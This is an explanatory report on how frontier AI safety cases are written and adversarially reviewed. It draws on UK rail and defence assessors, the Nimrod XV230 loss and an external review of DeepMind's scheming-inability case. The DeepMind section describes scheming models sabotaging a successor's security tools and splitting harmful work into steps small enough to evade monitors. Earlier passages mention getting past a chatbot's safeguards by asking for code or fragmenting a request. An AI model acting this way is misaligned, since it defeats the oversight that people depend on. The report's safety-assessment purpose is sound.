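# Adversarial Review of Frontier AI Safety Cases: How It Is Designed and Staffed

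## What a safety case is and why someone should attack it

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965. It later spread to railways, oil platforms and military aircraft. Since about 2024, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have begun to write similar arguments about whether their models are safe enough to train, use or release. Adversarial review, or challenge, is an attempt to show that such an argument is wrong or unsupported, so that its faults can be found before anyone acts on its conclusion. The reviewers may be employees of the developer, outsiders or a government body.

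Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with detailed design rules written by regulators. A company that followed the rules had done its duty, and after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to think about the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the company itself has to argue that the system is safe, and the reader starts by assuming it is unsafe. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's standard, the company must provide "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, adopted this definition in 2024. In nuclear power and petrochemicals, a regulator must accept the case before it grants a licence.

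### The parts of the argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. To see how these fit together, suppose a developer wants to offer a chatbot to the public through its own website, and worries that someone will use it to make a biological weapon. The figures in this example are invented.

- Top claim: of all requests for help with a biological weapon, at most 1 in 10,000 gets a usable answer.
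  - Sub-claim A: the chatbot refuses at least 99 of every 100 such requests.
    - Evidence: hired biologists typed in 5,000 such requests, and the chatbot answered 40.
  - Sub-claim B: a separate filter, which scans each answer before the user sees it, blocks at least 99 of every 100 dangerous ones.
    - Evidence: testers ran 2,000 dangerous texts through the filter, and 15 got past.

The scope is the public website, so a business customer who runs the chatbot without the filter falls outside the case. The objective is 1 in 10,000, and the developer has to defend that choice as well. The argument is that if 1 request in 100 gets past the chatbot, and 1 in 100 of the resulting answers gets past the filter, then 1 in 10,000 gets past both (1/100 × 1/100).

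This case rests on safeguards. Buhl and colleagues expected the first real safety cases to rest instead on inability, meaning that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. In their sketch, they set the limit at a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people, then argue that the model stays below a list of capability "red lines". They also expected inability arguments to stop holding as models improve. The methods behind the arguments that would replace them, such as arguments that the model can be trusted, were much weaker.

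A safety case is easy to confuse with a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. A framework covers the whole company, whereas a safety case concerns one system. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case that shows the developer followed its framework must also explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

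A risk report describes the risks of a developer's models and argues how large they are. It resembles a safety case, but its conclusion can be unfavourable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Claude's developer, Anthropic, commits the company to acknowledging when it thinks certain models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and then explaining whether the benefits justify those risks.

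### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

In the 2024 proposal from Buhl and colleagues, the developer writes the case before a major decision, such as a release. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and then it goes to whoever decides, perhaps the board or a regulator. Sometimes the same body reviews the case and makes the decision, as regulators do in some industries.

Anthropic's current procedure keeps the three roles but changes the timing somewhat. Its specialists draft the Risk Report, colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report when its case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic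 adds little to the risks other developers already impose. The reports come out every three to six months rather than with each release, although Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model.

Frameworks are now common. Four companies had published one when Buhl and colleagues wrote, and a 2025 survey by the evaluation organisation METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found capability thresholds in the frameworks of nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Full arguments about risk are rarer. Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026 and another in August. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing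 any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

### Why self-written arguments go wrong

Developers know their systems better than anyone else, which is a good reason for them to write the safety case. But they also want the case to reach a particular answer, and writing it lets them choose the evidence.

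The standard warning about safety cases comes from British military aviation. In September 2006, the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling. Nimrods had leaked fuel since the 1970s. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, said in a speech to the *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* that the ministry had outsourced the Nimrod safety case in 2004–5. The contractors produced a great deal of paperwork to support the claim that the aircraft was safe, but missed obvious risks. In the inquiry report, quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Haddon-Cave called the case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases more generally, and confirmation bias is one of her main objections.

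Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes, and honest people have it too. Suppose the chatbot in the example had answered 90 of the 5,000 test requests, nearly twice the permitted rate. The team would probably look for a fault in the test. It might decide that any textbook answers some of the biologists' questions, remove those questions, and count again. If the chatbot had answered only 40, nobody would have looked for a fault. Each correction may be reasonable, but the final figure still comes out too low because the team rechecked only the bad results.

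*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research in which it proved extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, but they accept this criticism as credible.

Commercial pressure has the same effect. A developer earns nothing from a model it holds back, and the people who write the safety case work for that developer. Anthropic concedes in its policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Competition has also changed what the company promises. An earlier version of the policy committed it to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment from the current version, reasoning that if a careful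 developer stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. A reader can accept that reasoning and still want someone else to check the risk estimates.

Another weakness is the form AI safety arguments tend to take. Feakins and colleagues complain that authors present a system as safe "because the developer cannot find issues with the system upon deployment". An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to fly because of design decisions that engineers made and recorded over years, with testing as one step among many. When the argument is that nobody found a problem, its strength depends on how hard they looked, but a cursory search that finds nothing produces the same sentence in the safety case as a thorough one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, would rather have developers focus on collecting evidence than on writing safety cases.

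### Testing, auditing, checking and challenging

Outsiders can examine a developer's safety work in several ways, and the word "review" covers all of them. The chatbot example illustrates the differences fairly well.

Testing a model means measuring what it does. More tests of the chatbot might show that it refuses only 90 of 100 dangerous requests in a language the biologists did not use, which would disprove sub-claim A. But no number of such tests can establish whether 1 in 10,000 is a low enough rate, or whether multiplying the two failure rates was valid.

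A compliance audit compares what the developer did with what it had committed to do. An auditor might find that the tests used an older version of the chatbot than the one on the website, or that engineers had switched the filter off for a week. A developer can pass such an audit even if its safety argument is bad, since it may have followed every step of a poor procedure. Anthropic commissions a review of this kind roughly once a year and limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing more broadly, to include verifying the developer's safety claims as well as evaluating against standards.

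Checking an argument means taking it as written and asking whether it holds together. Buhl and colleagues give this job to the reviewer, who asks whether the sub-claims, if true, would establish the top claim, whether the evidence supports them, and whether a few of the results can be reproduced. A good checker would question the multiplication, which works only if the filter does as well on answers that the chatbot has been tricked into writing as it did on the testers' 2,000 texts. A user who asks for the answer in code might get past both the chatbot and the filter. At worst, the filter would block none of these answers, and 1 request in 100 would succeed, which is a hundred times the stated limit.

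However, a checker who looks only at what is on the page can approve a case in which every line is right but the danger lies elsewhere. A challenger supposes that the chatbot did help someone build a weapon and asks how it happened. Perhaps the attacker broke the project into fifty harmless-looking questions and asked them on different days. None of the fifty counts as a request for help with a weapon, so neither failure rate covers them, and the top claim could be true while the public is in danger. Or perhaps the attacker stole the model and ran it without the filter, a scenario outside the scope of the case. The challenger can then try the first route to see whether it works.

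The two jobs also reward different behaviour. A checker is finished at the end of the document, but a challenger who gets there with nothing to report has either met a sound argument or not looked hard enough, and the reader cannot tell which. AISI made this point about searches for negative evidence in general, saying that a search that found nothing can be trusted only if there are separate reasons to think the searchers were capable and had an incentive to succeed.

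In practice, a single review often mixes checking and challenge. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers assess the strength of a Risk Report's reasoning and state any disagreement with its key claims. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the section's argument did not adequately support its conclusion, which a test score could not have shown.

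### The danger of false authority

The main objection to adversarial review, which has some merit, is that it may give safety cases an authority they have not earned, because nobody yet knows how to make them rigorous. AISI wrote in 2024 that full safety cases were not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of the day. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Even in the older industries, Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. If experts cannot agree on what an adequate case looks like, a reviewer's approval mostly shows that the reviewer and the developer share an opinion, but a board or a newspaper may treat it as much stronger evidence of safety.

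Knowing about a gap in an argument can help a decision-maker even when nobody knows how to fill it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies this idea in a trial safety case for a coding agent. The case lists the controls and evidence that would have to exist before anyone could argue that the agent is safe to deploy, and the decision-maker uses it to choose whether to pay for more work. A challenger who adds a missing item to such a list therefore helps the decision-maker.

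This seems a good answer when the challenge finds a problem. In the chatbot example, the fifty harmless questions are a problem whether or not anyone has a theory of what a perfect safety case would contain. The answer is much weaker when the challenge finds nothing, because the value of that result depends on the reviewers' skill, time and access. Buhl and colleagues advised decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods were more robust, but urged developers to write them anyway because the methods would not improve otherwise. Similarly, readers should give little weight to a review that found no problems until they know how the reviewers searched.

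Four kinds of challenger do this work. Internal stress-testing teams are employees the developer assigns to attack its own safety claims. External reviewers are people or organisations outside the developer, such as METR, that examine its safety argument and report a judgement. Government institutes and regulators examine developers' claims on behalf of the public, and some have legal powers to demand information. Paid independent critics earn a fee or a prize for the flaws they find.

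## Independent safety assessors in UK rail and defence

For decades, British rail and defence projects have paid someone outside the project to judge whether a safety case is sound. Most industries call this person an independent safety assessor, but the Ministry of Defence uses "auditor". The defence role began with an interim version of Defence Standard 00-56, the ministry's safety standard for equipment, according to the safety consultant Peter Froome. The word "auditor" is a little misleading. Slides from the Institution of Engineering and Technology describe traditional auditing of procedures as a fairly small part of the job. The auditor also looks for flaws in the safety argument and carries out separate analyses.

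### How the role works in defence

To illustrate the ministry's actual procedure, suppose it is buying a surveillance drone, and the contractor's safety case claims that the drone will land itself within a minute of losing contact with its operator.

The Ministry of Defence first decides whether the project needs an auditor. Guidance from DE&S (2011), the part of the ministry that buys and supports equipment, shows that the rules varied by type of project. Ship projects had to have an auditor unless they were simple or low-risk, aircraft projects needed one in the higher risk classes, and land vehicle projects were only advised to have one. A team that went without one had to record its reasons. Under the current version of the standard, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the ministry appoints the auditor. In 2011 a project team could also tell the contractor to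 hire one, provided the team found the choice acceptable.

Written terms of reference come next, preferably before anyone signs a contract. They set out what the auditor will examine and what nobody may ask the auditor to do. The auditor then writes an audit plan, which must state and justify how independent the auditor is. One ministry contract on Contracts Finder, the government's procurement website, gives the auditor four weeks from the award to produce an interim plan and get the ministry's safety manager to accept it.

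The contractor must give the auditor reasonable access to the "information set", the body of data that would let someone else review and repeat the safety work. The auditor reads documents, interviews staff, watches trials and may run separate analyses. One technique is the vertical slice, in which the auditor picks a single requirement and traces it through to testing. For the drone, the auditor would find the landing requirement in the design, then the software that carries it out, then the record of the test that showed it working. The auditor also checks that the precautions listed on paper exist in the equipment and the training courses.

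Each audit finding goes into an issues log, along with what has been done about it. DE&S classes findings as non-conformances, deficiencies or areas for improvement. The current standard requires an assessment of each finding's significance, but its section on audits sets no severity scale. The contractor agrees the remedies with the ministry through a safety committee, and the auditor follows each issue until it is resolved.

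The assessor issues formal reports before major milestones, such as the first trials or entry into service. Each report assesses the safety argument, lists the documents examined and gives conclusions. The contractor and the ministry's project manager receive it at the same time, so neither can soften it before the other reads it.

The auditor cannot stop the project. DE&S describes the role as providing an independent second opinion, which the customer may overrule but should record a robust justification for doing so. An auditor who still has serious concerns has a "right and duty" to raise them, even when they lie outside the agreed scope, and to take unresolved ones to a safety management office elsewhere in the ministry. That office can advise, but the project team still decides.

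Auditors must also limit the advice they give. The drone's auditor may point out which standards cover automatic landing but may not design the landing system, because the auditor would then be judging their own work in the next report. DE&S tells teams that want detailed help to hire a separate consultant.

### How the role works on the railways

Rail law creates a similar arrangement through the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment, an EU regulation of 2013 that Britain kept after leaving the EU. It applies when someone changes the railway. The company making the change, known as the proposer, decides whether independent assessment is needed by judging whether the change affects safety and, if so, whether it is significant. To judge significance, the company considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and how easily it could be monitored or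 reversed. If the company decides that the change is not significant, it records its reasons and needs no independent assessment.

For a significant change, the company lists the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable. It can do this by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the change with a similar system already known to be safe, or by estimating the risk directly. An assessment body, usually appointed by the company, examines how the company applied this process and the results. The body must meet an international standard for inspection organisations and hold accreditation or official recognition. It writes a safety assessment report, and the company must document and justify any disagreement with it. The company then signs a declaration that it has the hazards under control.

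Signalling has additional rules under the European standard EN 50129. The supplier of an electronic signalling system writes a safety case, and an independent assessor examines it. The more safety depends on a function, the more separation the standard requires between the people who design it and the people who check it. The standard also lets suppliers reuse accepted safety cases. Once an assessor has accepted the case for a type of signalling computer, the case for the next station to install it can rely on the accepted one and cover only that station's track layout and settings.

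### Competence and independence

The IET and the British Computer Society publish a code of practice for assessors, and a UK working group on independent safety assessment maintains it along with a competence framework. DE&S told its auditors to follow the code, which covers independence, competence, proportionality, escalation and the priority of safety over other concerns. Under the code, assessors are independent if no commercial, financial or other interests would compromise their judgement. The ministry cites this test as good practice in the current standard.

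One way to pass that test is to use an assessor from a wholly separate organisation, which DE&S calls "highly desirable". But DE&S accepts a sister company, or a department of the contractor that is independent up to board level, if the project team can justify the arrangement. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex H* (2026) sets out similarly flexible general audit principles, under which auditors should be independent of the audited activity whenever possible.

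An auditor needs to know the law and the standard methods of safety analysis, such as fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The auditor must also understand the technology, be able to audit, and have the character to remain independent. DE&S lists the ability to "identify, record and investigate clues suggesting possible problems". Few individuals have all these qualities, so DE&S prefers a team of named people who have them collectively. An auditor who has too little time or money must say so, and DE&S regards a shortage of resources as a poor reason to narrow the work.

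### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Much of the DE&S guidance is a response to the loss of Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230. The aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Helmand province on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) called the accident the biggest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War.

Fuel most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and collected in a compartment where a hot-air duct set it alight. The danger had built up over twenty years, as engineers fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. In November 2004 a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which should have been a warning. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, replied to the inquiry that the cause "will never finally be determined" (quoted by the Business & Human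 Rights Resource Centre in *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). Most of the wreckage had disappeared, but a British and an American accident investigation agency both confirmed the main conclusions.

The safety case should have caught the problem. BAE Systems carried out its first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included H73, the fire hazard from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.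 The project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports. It had sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, where its representatives asked no intelligent questions. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant" and concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

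Nobody had clearly defined QinetiQ's role, which was part of the problem. The project team never properly appointed an auditor for the safety case, and QinetiQ never asked for clarification. The ministry could therefore believe that an independent company had checked the case even if QinetiQ thought it was giving advice. For this reason, DE&S later required written terms of reference and told projects to avoid the abbreviation "ISA", because the "A" could stand for either "auditor" or "adviser".

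The adviser, QinetiQ, and the people it was supposed to check also tended to think the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became an exercise in filling in forms. QinetiQ's independence from BAE Systems made no difference because QinetiQ did not look at the reports, where a sceptical reader would probably have noticed how many hazards were still open.

Some reviewers did examine the Nimrod. In 1998 an independent airworthiness team from the Inspectorate of Flight Safety warned that the fleet was trying to do as much as ever with far fewer people. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Nimrod Review, records that the warning was dismissed in notes of a ministry meeting as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The inspectorate disappeared in the reorganisations that followed. Over the same years, the ministry's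 logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20%. A former senior officer recalled that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. A better adviser in 2004 might therefore have found the fire hazard and still struggled to get anyone to act on it.

Haddon-Cave recommended a new airworthiness regime under an independent authority, and a culture in which people ask questions. He wanted the ministry to bring safety cases back in-house, make them shorter and more focused, and rename them "Risk Cases". He also criticised military safety cases generally, partly because audits checked the process and ignored the product (Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). In December 2009 he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including the independent authority (*Nimrod Review*, 2009). QinetiQ commissioned its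 own review and created the post of Group Safety Director (GovConWire, 2010).

Feakins and colleagues write that the ministry reviewed and rejected the idea of a "Risk Case". They object to AI researchers' proposals to use risk cases alongside safety cases, because risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases.

### Evidence that assessment reduces accidents

The evidence is weak, and most of it concerns safety cases as a whole, which makes it impossible to isolate the assessor's contribution. DE&S states that when a project cuts back its audit, fixing the resulting deficiencies costs far more than the cut saved, but it cites only "experience" and gives no figures.

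The best numbers on the costs and benefits of safety cases come from North Sea oil, where companies have had to write them since the aftermath of the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) cites an estimate that the savings from avoided accidents were more than twice the total cost, even counting only insured losses. The estimate compares actual accidents with those predicted from the historical record. But Piper Alpha frightened the whole industry, and companies would surely have changed some of their equipment and habits even without safety cases, so the estimate includes savings that safety cases didn't produce.

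Wilkinson's *Review of Leveson Paper* uses the North Sea data to argue against Nancy Leveson's doubts about safety cases, and complains that she gave too much space to the Nimrod. The complaint is fair, because the public record is bound to contain more failures of assessment than successes. When an assessor finds a hazard and the contractor removes it, there is no crash for a judge to report on.

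*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges, as Buhl and colleagues did, that there is no conclusive evidence that safety cases work. In an earlier paper, Habli and colleagues argued that the useful question is whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and noted that the effects of most safety activities are very hard to measure. The effects of independent assessors are very hard to measure too. A competent outsider who reads the evidence will probably catch some mistakes, but nobody can say how many accidents this prevents.

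### What carries over to AI

Much of the procedure would transfer easily to AI. A developer could write terms of reference before a review begins, let the reviewer see the underlying data, send the findings to its board and its safety team on the same day, and record its reasons whenever it overrules a finding. It could just as easily repeat the Nimrod mistake, since a developer that has released many models without a disaster may come to feel that the next one is "safe anyway".

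The technical work is harder to copy. The drone's auditor could trace the landing requirement to a particular piece of software. An auditor would find no such piece for a chatbot's requirement to refuse help with weapons, because the refusals come from billions of numbers adjusted during training. The ministry has met this difficulty in its own purchases. In its current defence standard, it acknowledges that tracing requirements through to the software may be impossible in systems that use machine learning, and it asks the contractor for "alternative arguments" instead, without specifying what a good one would look like.

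Rail and defence assessors also benefit from designs that stay the same. The Nimrod's dangerous ducts were there for decades, so there was ample time to find them. A signalling supplier can reuse an accepted case because the next computer is the same as the last one. AI developers replace their models within months, and each new model may be able to do things that the last could not. Rail companies may show that a risk is acceptable by comparing their system with a similar one, but this comparison is weaker for a new AI model because its new abilities are usually the reason for worry.

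Fault trees need a list of possible failures, which engineers in older industries have compiled over many years, often after things went wrong. AISI wrote in 2024 that every approach to measuring and reducing the risks of very capable AI models depended on open scientific or engineering questions. Researchers disagreed about whether such models would try to get around the safety measures. A defence auditor can ask whether a contractor has followed good practice that is "relevant and up to date", but an AI reviewer often has no settled practice to compare with.

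Frontier AI also lacks accident statistics. If an airline's estimate of how often engines fail is wrong, years of flights will eventually expose the error. Nobody can check the one-in-ten-million yearly limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues this way, because the catastrophes it concerns have not happened.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues point to a further gap. Older safety cases concern a particular use in a particular place, whereas the new ones for frontier AI mostly concern what a model can do, regardless of setting. The researchers would treat the argument about the model as one part of a larger case that also covers the surrounding system and its users. This would give assessors a familiar kind of case to review when, say, a hospital uses a model to help with diagnosis. It seems less helpful for a chatbot open to the public, which people can use in almost any setting.

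Feakins and colleagues argue more generally that the record of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, which supporters of AI safety cases cite, is relevant only if AI developers also adopt those industries' working methods. The same applies to independent review. A developer that appoints an outsider as an independent assessor without giving them access to the evidence has adopted little more than the title.

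The Ministry of Defence could choose from a list of organisations it had already judged competent, and assessors had their own code and competence framework. AI has no comparable profession and too few qualified reviewers. For new technologies where formal training may not yet exist, the defence standard lets contractors rely more on skills from related fields and bring in outside advice. An AI review could similarly pair researchers who know how models fail with an experienced safety assessor who can recognise flawed safety arguments.

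## How a reviewer takes a safety argument apart

In April 2026, a group of outside reviewers published a detailed critique of a safety case that Google DeepMind had written for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes the faults they found and how they found them.

The safety case DeepMind published in May 2025 concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming even if it had such goals, and did not try to show that it had none.

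Six people worked on the review for one day a week over three months, or about four person-months. Between them they knew system safety, machine learning, AI testing and governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

### Drawing the argument

The reviewers used Claims-Argument-Evidence, or CAE, a notation for drawing a safety case as a tree. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of something people observed, such as a test report. An argument is the reason why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim above it. In simplified form, DeepMind's tree looks like this:

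- Top claim: the model could not cause severe harm, even if it had bad goals.
  - What harm requires: a model with bad goals would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
    - Evidence: published research and DeepMind's own analysis of threats.
  - What Gemini lacks: Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have that level of stealth, or does not have that awareness.
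    - Evidence: five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

Situational awareness here means that a model knows facts about language models and about where it is running, can use those facts, and looks for more.

If harm requires both abilities and Gemini lacks at least one, the conclusion follows. A critic has to dispute one of those claims, the evidence for them, or the meaning of their terms. The reviewers disputed the first claim. They thought a model with only one of the abilities could still do severe damage, so they wanted DeepMind to show that Gemini lacked both.

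In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed a stricter method of the same name for building and checking such trees, partly as a defence against confirmation bias. The case's writers first argue for safety, then they or others search for reasons to doubt the argument, and finally someone decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. The goal is an "indefeasible" case, meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

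Under Assurance 2.0, each step should follow with certainty from the ones below it wherever possible, so that "doubts have nowhere to hide". If a step needs an extra assumption, the author adds it to the tree as a side claim and supports it with evidence. In the earlier example, the chatbot's developer multiplied two failure rates, which assumes the filter works equally well on answers a user has tricked out of the chatbot. Under this method, the developer would have to write that assumption down, and most readers would then see the problem.

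### Fixing the claim and its scope

The reviewers first tried to find out what decision DeepMind's case was meant to support, but could not. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model and its tests, cites the case, so the case may have played a part in the release. But the September 2025 version of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its capability levels for misalignment "exploratory" and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The reviewers listed 14 purposes DeepMind might have had, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

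How much evidence a reviewer should demand depends on whether the safety case was meant as research or as support for a real deployment decision. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues held DeepMind's case to the standard for a real deployment decision. They complained, for example, that DeepMind had published no hazard log, the running list of dangers that engineers in older industries keep. If DeepMind meant the case as research, complaints of this kind are much weaker.

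They then compared the top claim with the argument under it. In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm. In the text, it argued only about harm through scheming when the model was used inside the company. The abstract was also more cautious, calling the model "almost certainly incapable". A reader who saw only the diagram might think that the case covered misuse by terrorists, which it did not.

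DeepMind also did not define "severe harm" in the case. In another paper, it had described such harm as serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers replied that nobody could review the case without a definition, so they wrote their own based on a New York law and British government guidance. They defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

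"Internal deployment" was almost as vague. It could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain products with billions of users.

The argument's period of validity was also a problem. DeepMind expected it to cover the model's immediate successors within four months, but during that time its engineers would be trying to improve planning and the ability to reason about what other people think. Both abilities make a model more useful and also better at deception. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say which observations would show that the case had expired.

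### Modelling the system and finding routes to harm

DeepMind mainly tested the language model by itself, but a company that uses a model for real work surrounds it with other software. To see what the tests had left out, the reviewers mapped the whole system as eleven components. Besides the language model, these included the people who set tasks and approve results, the software that runs the model through many steps, its stored memory, its tools and the monitors that watch it.

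The claim that Gemini lacks situational awareness may become false over time. A model may know little about where it is running when a tester first switches it on, but a great deal a month later if the surrounding software gives it internal documents and keeps its notes between sessions.

Next, the reviewers made their own list of ways in which an AI system inside Google could cause severe harm. They recommend doing this before studying the developer's list, so that the developer's ideas do not limit their own. They worked out four routes in detail:

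- A model with bad goals helps to write the security and testing tools that engineers will use on its successor, and quietly weakens them.
- Staff rely on AI so heavily that they stop understanding the systems they are supposed to oversee.
- A model with bad goals does the damage itself, through a chain of small actions that each look harmless.
- An employee gives a model too much access by mistake.

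In one example of an employee's mistake, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of Google's cloud service. The change passes the automatic checks and a colleague approves it. When traffic rises, the service fails, taking down systems at airlines, hospitals and payment companies. The agent can cause this without stealth or situational awareness, as long as it can write code.

That example contradicts DeepMind's top claim as worded, but it describes an accident unrelated to scheming, and DeepMind could answer it by adding two words to the claim. The chain of small actions is a more serious challenge because it concerns the kind of harm DeepMind meant to rule out. If the surrounding software splits a job into steps too small to trigger a monitor, the model needs less stealth than DeepMind assumed. The reviewers did not test whether Gemini could do this, and they rated the plausibility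 of each route using their own judgement.

### Testing the inferences

Two reviewers checked the logic of every step in the tree. Each took one half and then criticised the other's work. They recorded each problem as a defeater, a specific reason to doubt some part of the case.

A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. In the chatbot example, the test in another language would rebut the claim that the chatbot refuses at least 99 of 100 dangerous requests, because it refused only 90. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, the hired biologists may have phrased their requests so bluntly that any chatbot would have refused them. The chatbot might still refuse 99 of 100 subtler requests, but the test gives no reason to believe it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox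 and colleagues, 2025) adds an undermining defeater, which attacks the quality of the evidence, for example by showing that a grader miscounted the refusals.

How the developer should respond depends on the type of defeater. Better tests can remove an undercutting defeater, but if a rebutting defeater is correct, the developer has to change the system or withdraw the claim.

Many of the reviewers' objections were undercutting. For instance, DeepMind assumed that its test tasks reflected the stealth real scheming would require, but its diagram connected the evidence to this claim with no argument in between. Feakins and colleagues found the same fault in another AI safety case, which gave evidence that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim.

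The reviewers looked most closely at the claim about what an AI system would need to cause severe harm. DeepMind argued that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause such harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. It labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.

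The reviewers offered two counter-examples in which nobody at the company had to hide anything for large losses to occur. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses that the reviewers put at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

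CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. The CrowdStrike failure contradicts the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. But both events were accidents, and DeepMind was arguing about deliberate harm. Someone who wants to do damage must make a harmful change look ordinary, which takes at least some stealth. They may need far less stealth than the most skilled humans have, because faulty changes got through both companies' controls without any concealment.

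The reviewers also read the research that DeepMind had cited as evidence of an expert consensus on situational awareness, and found an omission they would have missed by checking only DeepMind's own text. DeepMind had cited one of the papers, by Ngo and colleagues, for its argument that situational awareness makes deception possible, but left out the failures it describes that don't require such awareness. These include reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it.

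### Listing the defeaters

The finished list has 20 defeaters, and the reviewers mark 10 of them as ones DeepMind had already noted. By publishing these, DeepMind made the reviewers' work considerably easier. For example, it had acknowledged that it had tested few humans for comparison and that an AI agent might act too fast for its overseers. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither resolved these doubts nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable, so they considered the case incomplete.

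A defeater is useful only if it is specific enough for someone to answer. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". After surveying 46 papers, they designed a standard card for describing a defeater. The card records which claim the defeater affects, why it matters, who raised it and with what expertise, when and where the problem arises, and what can be done about it.

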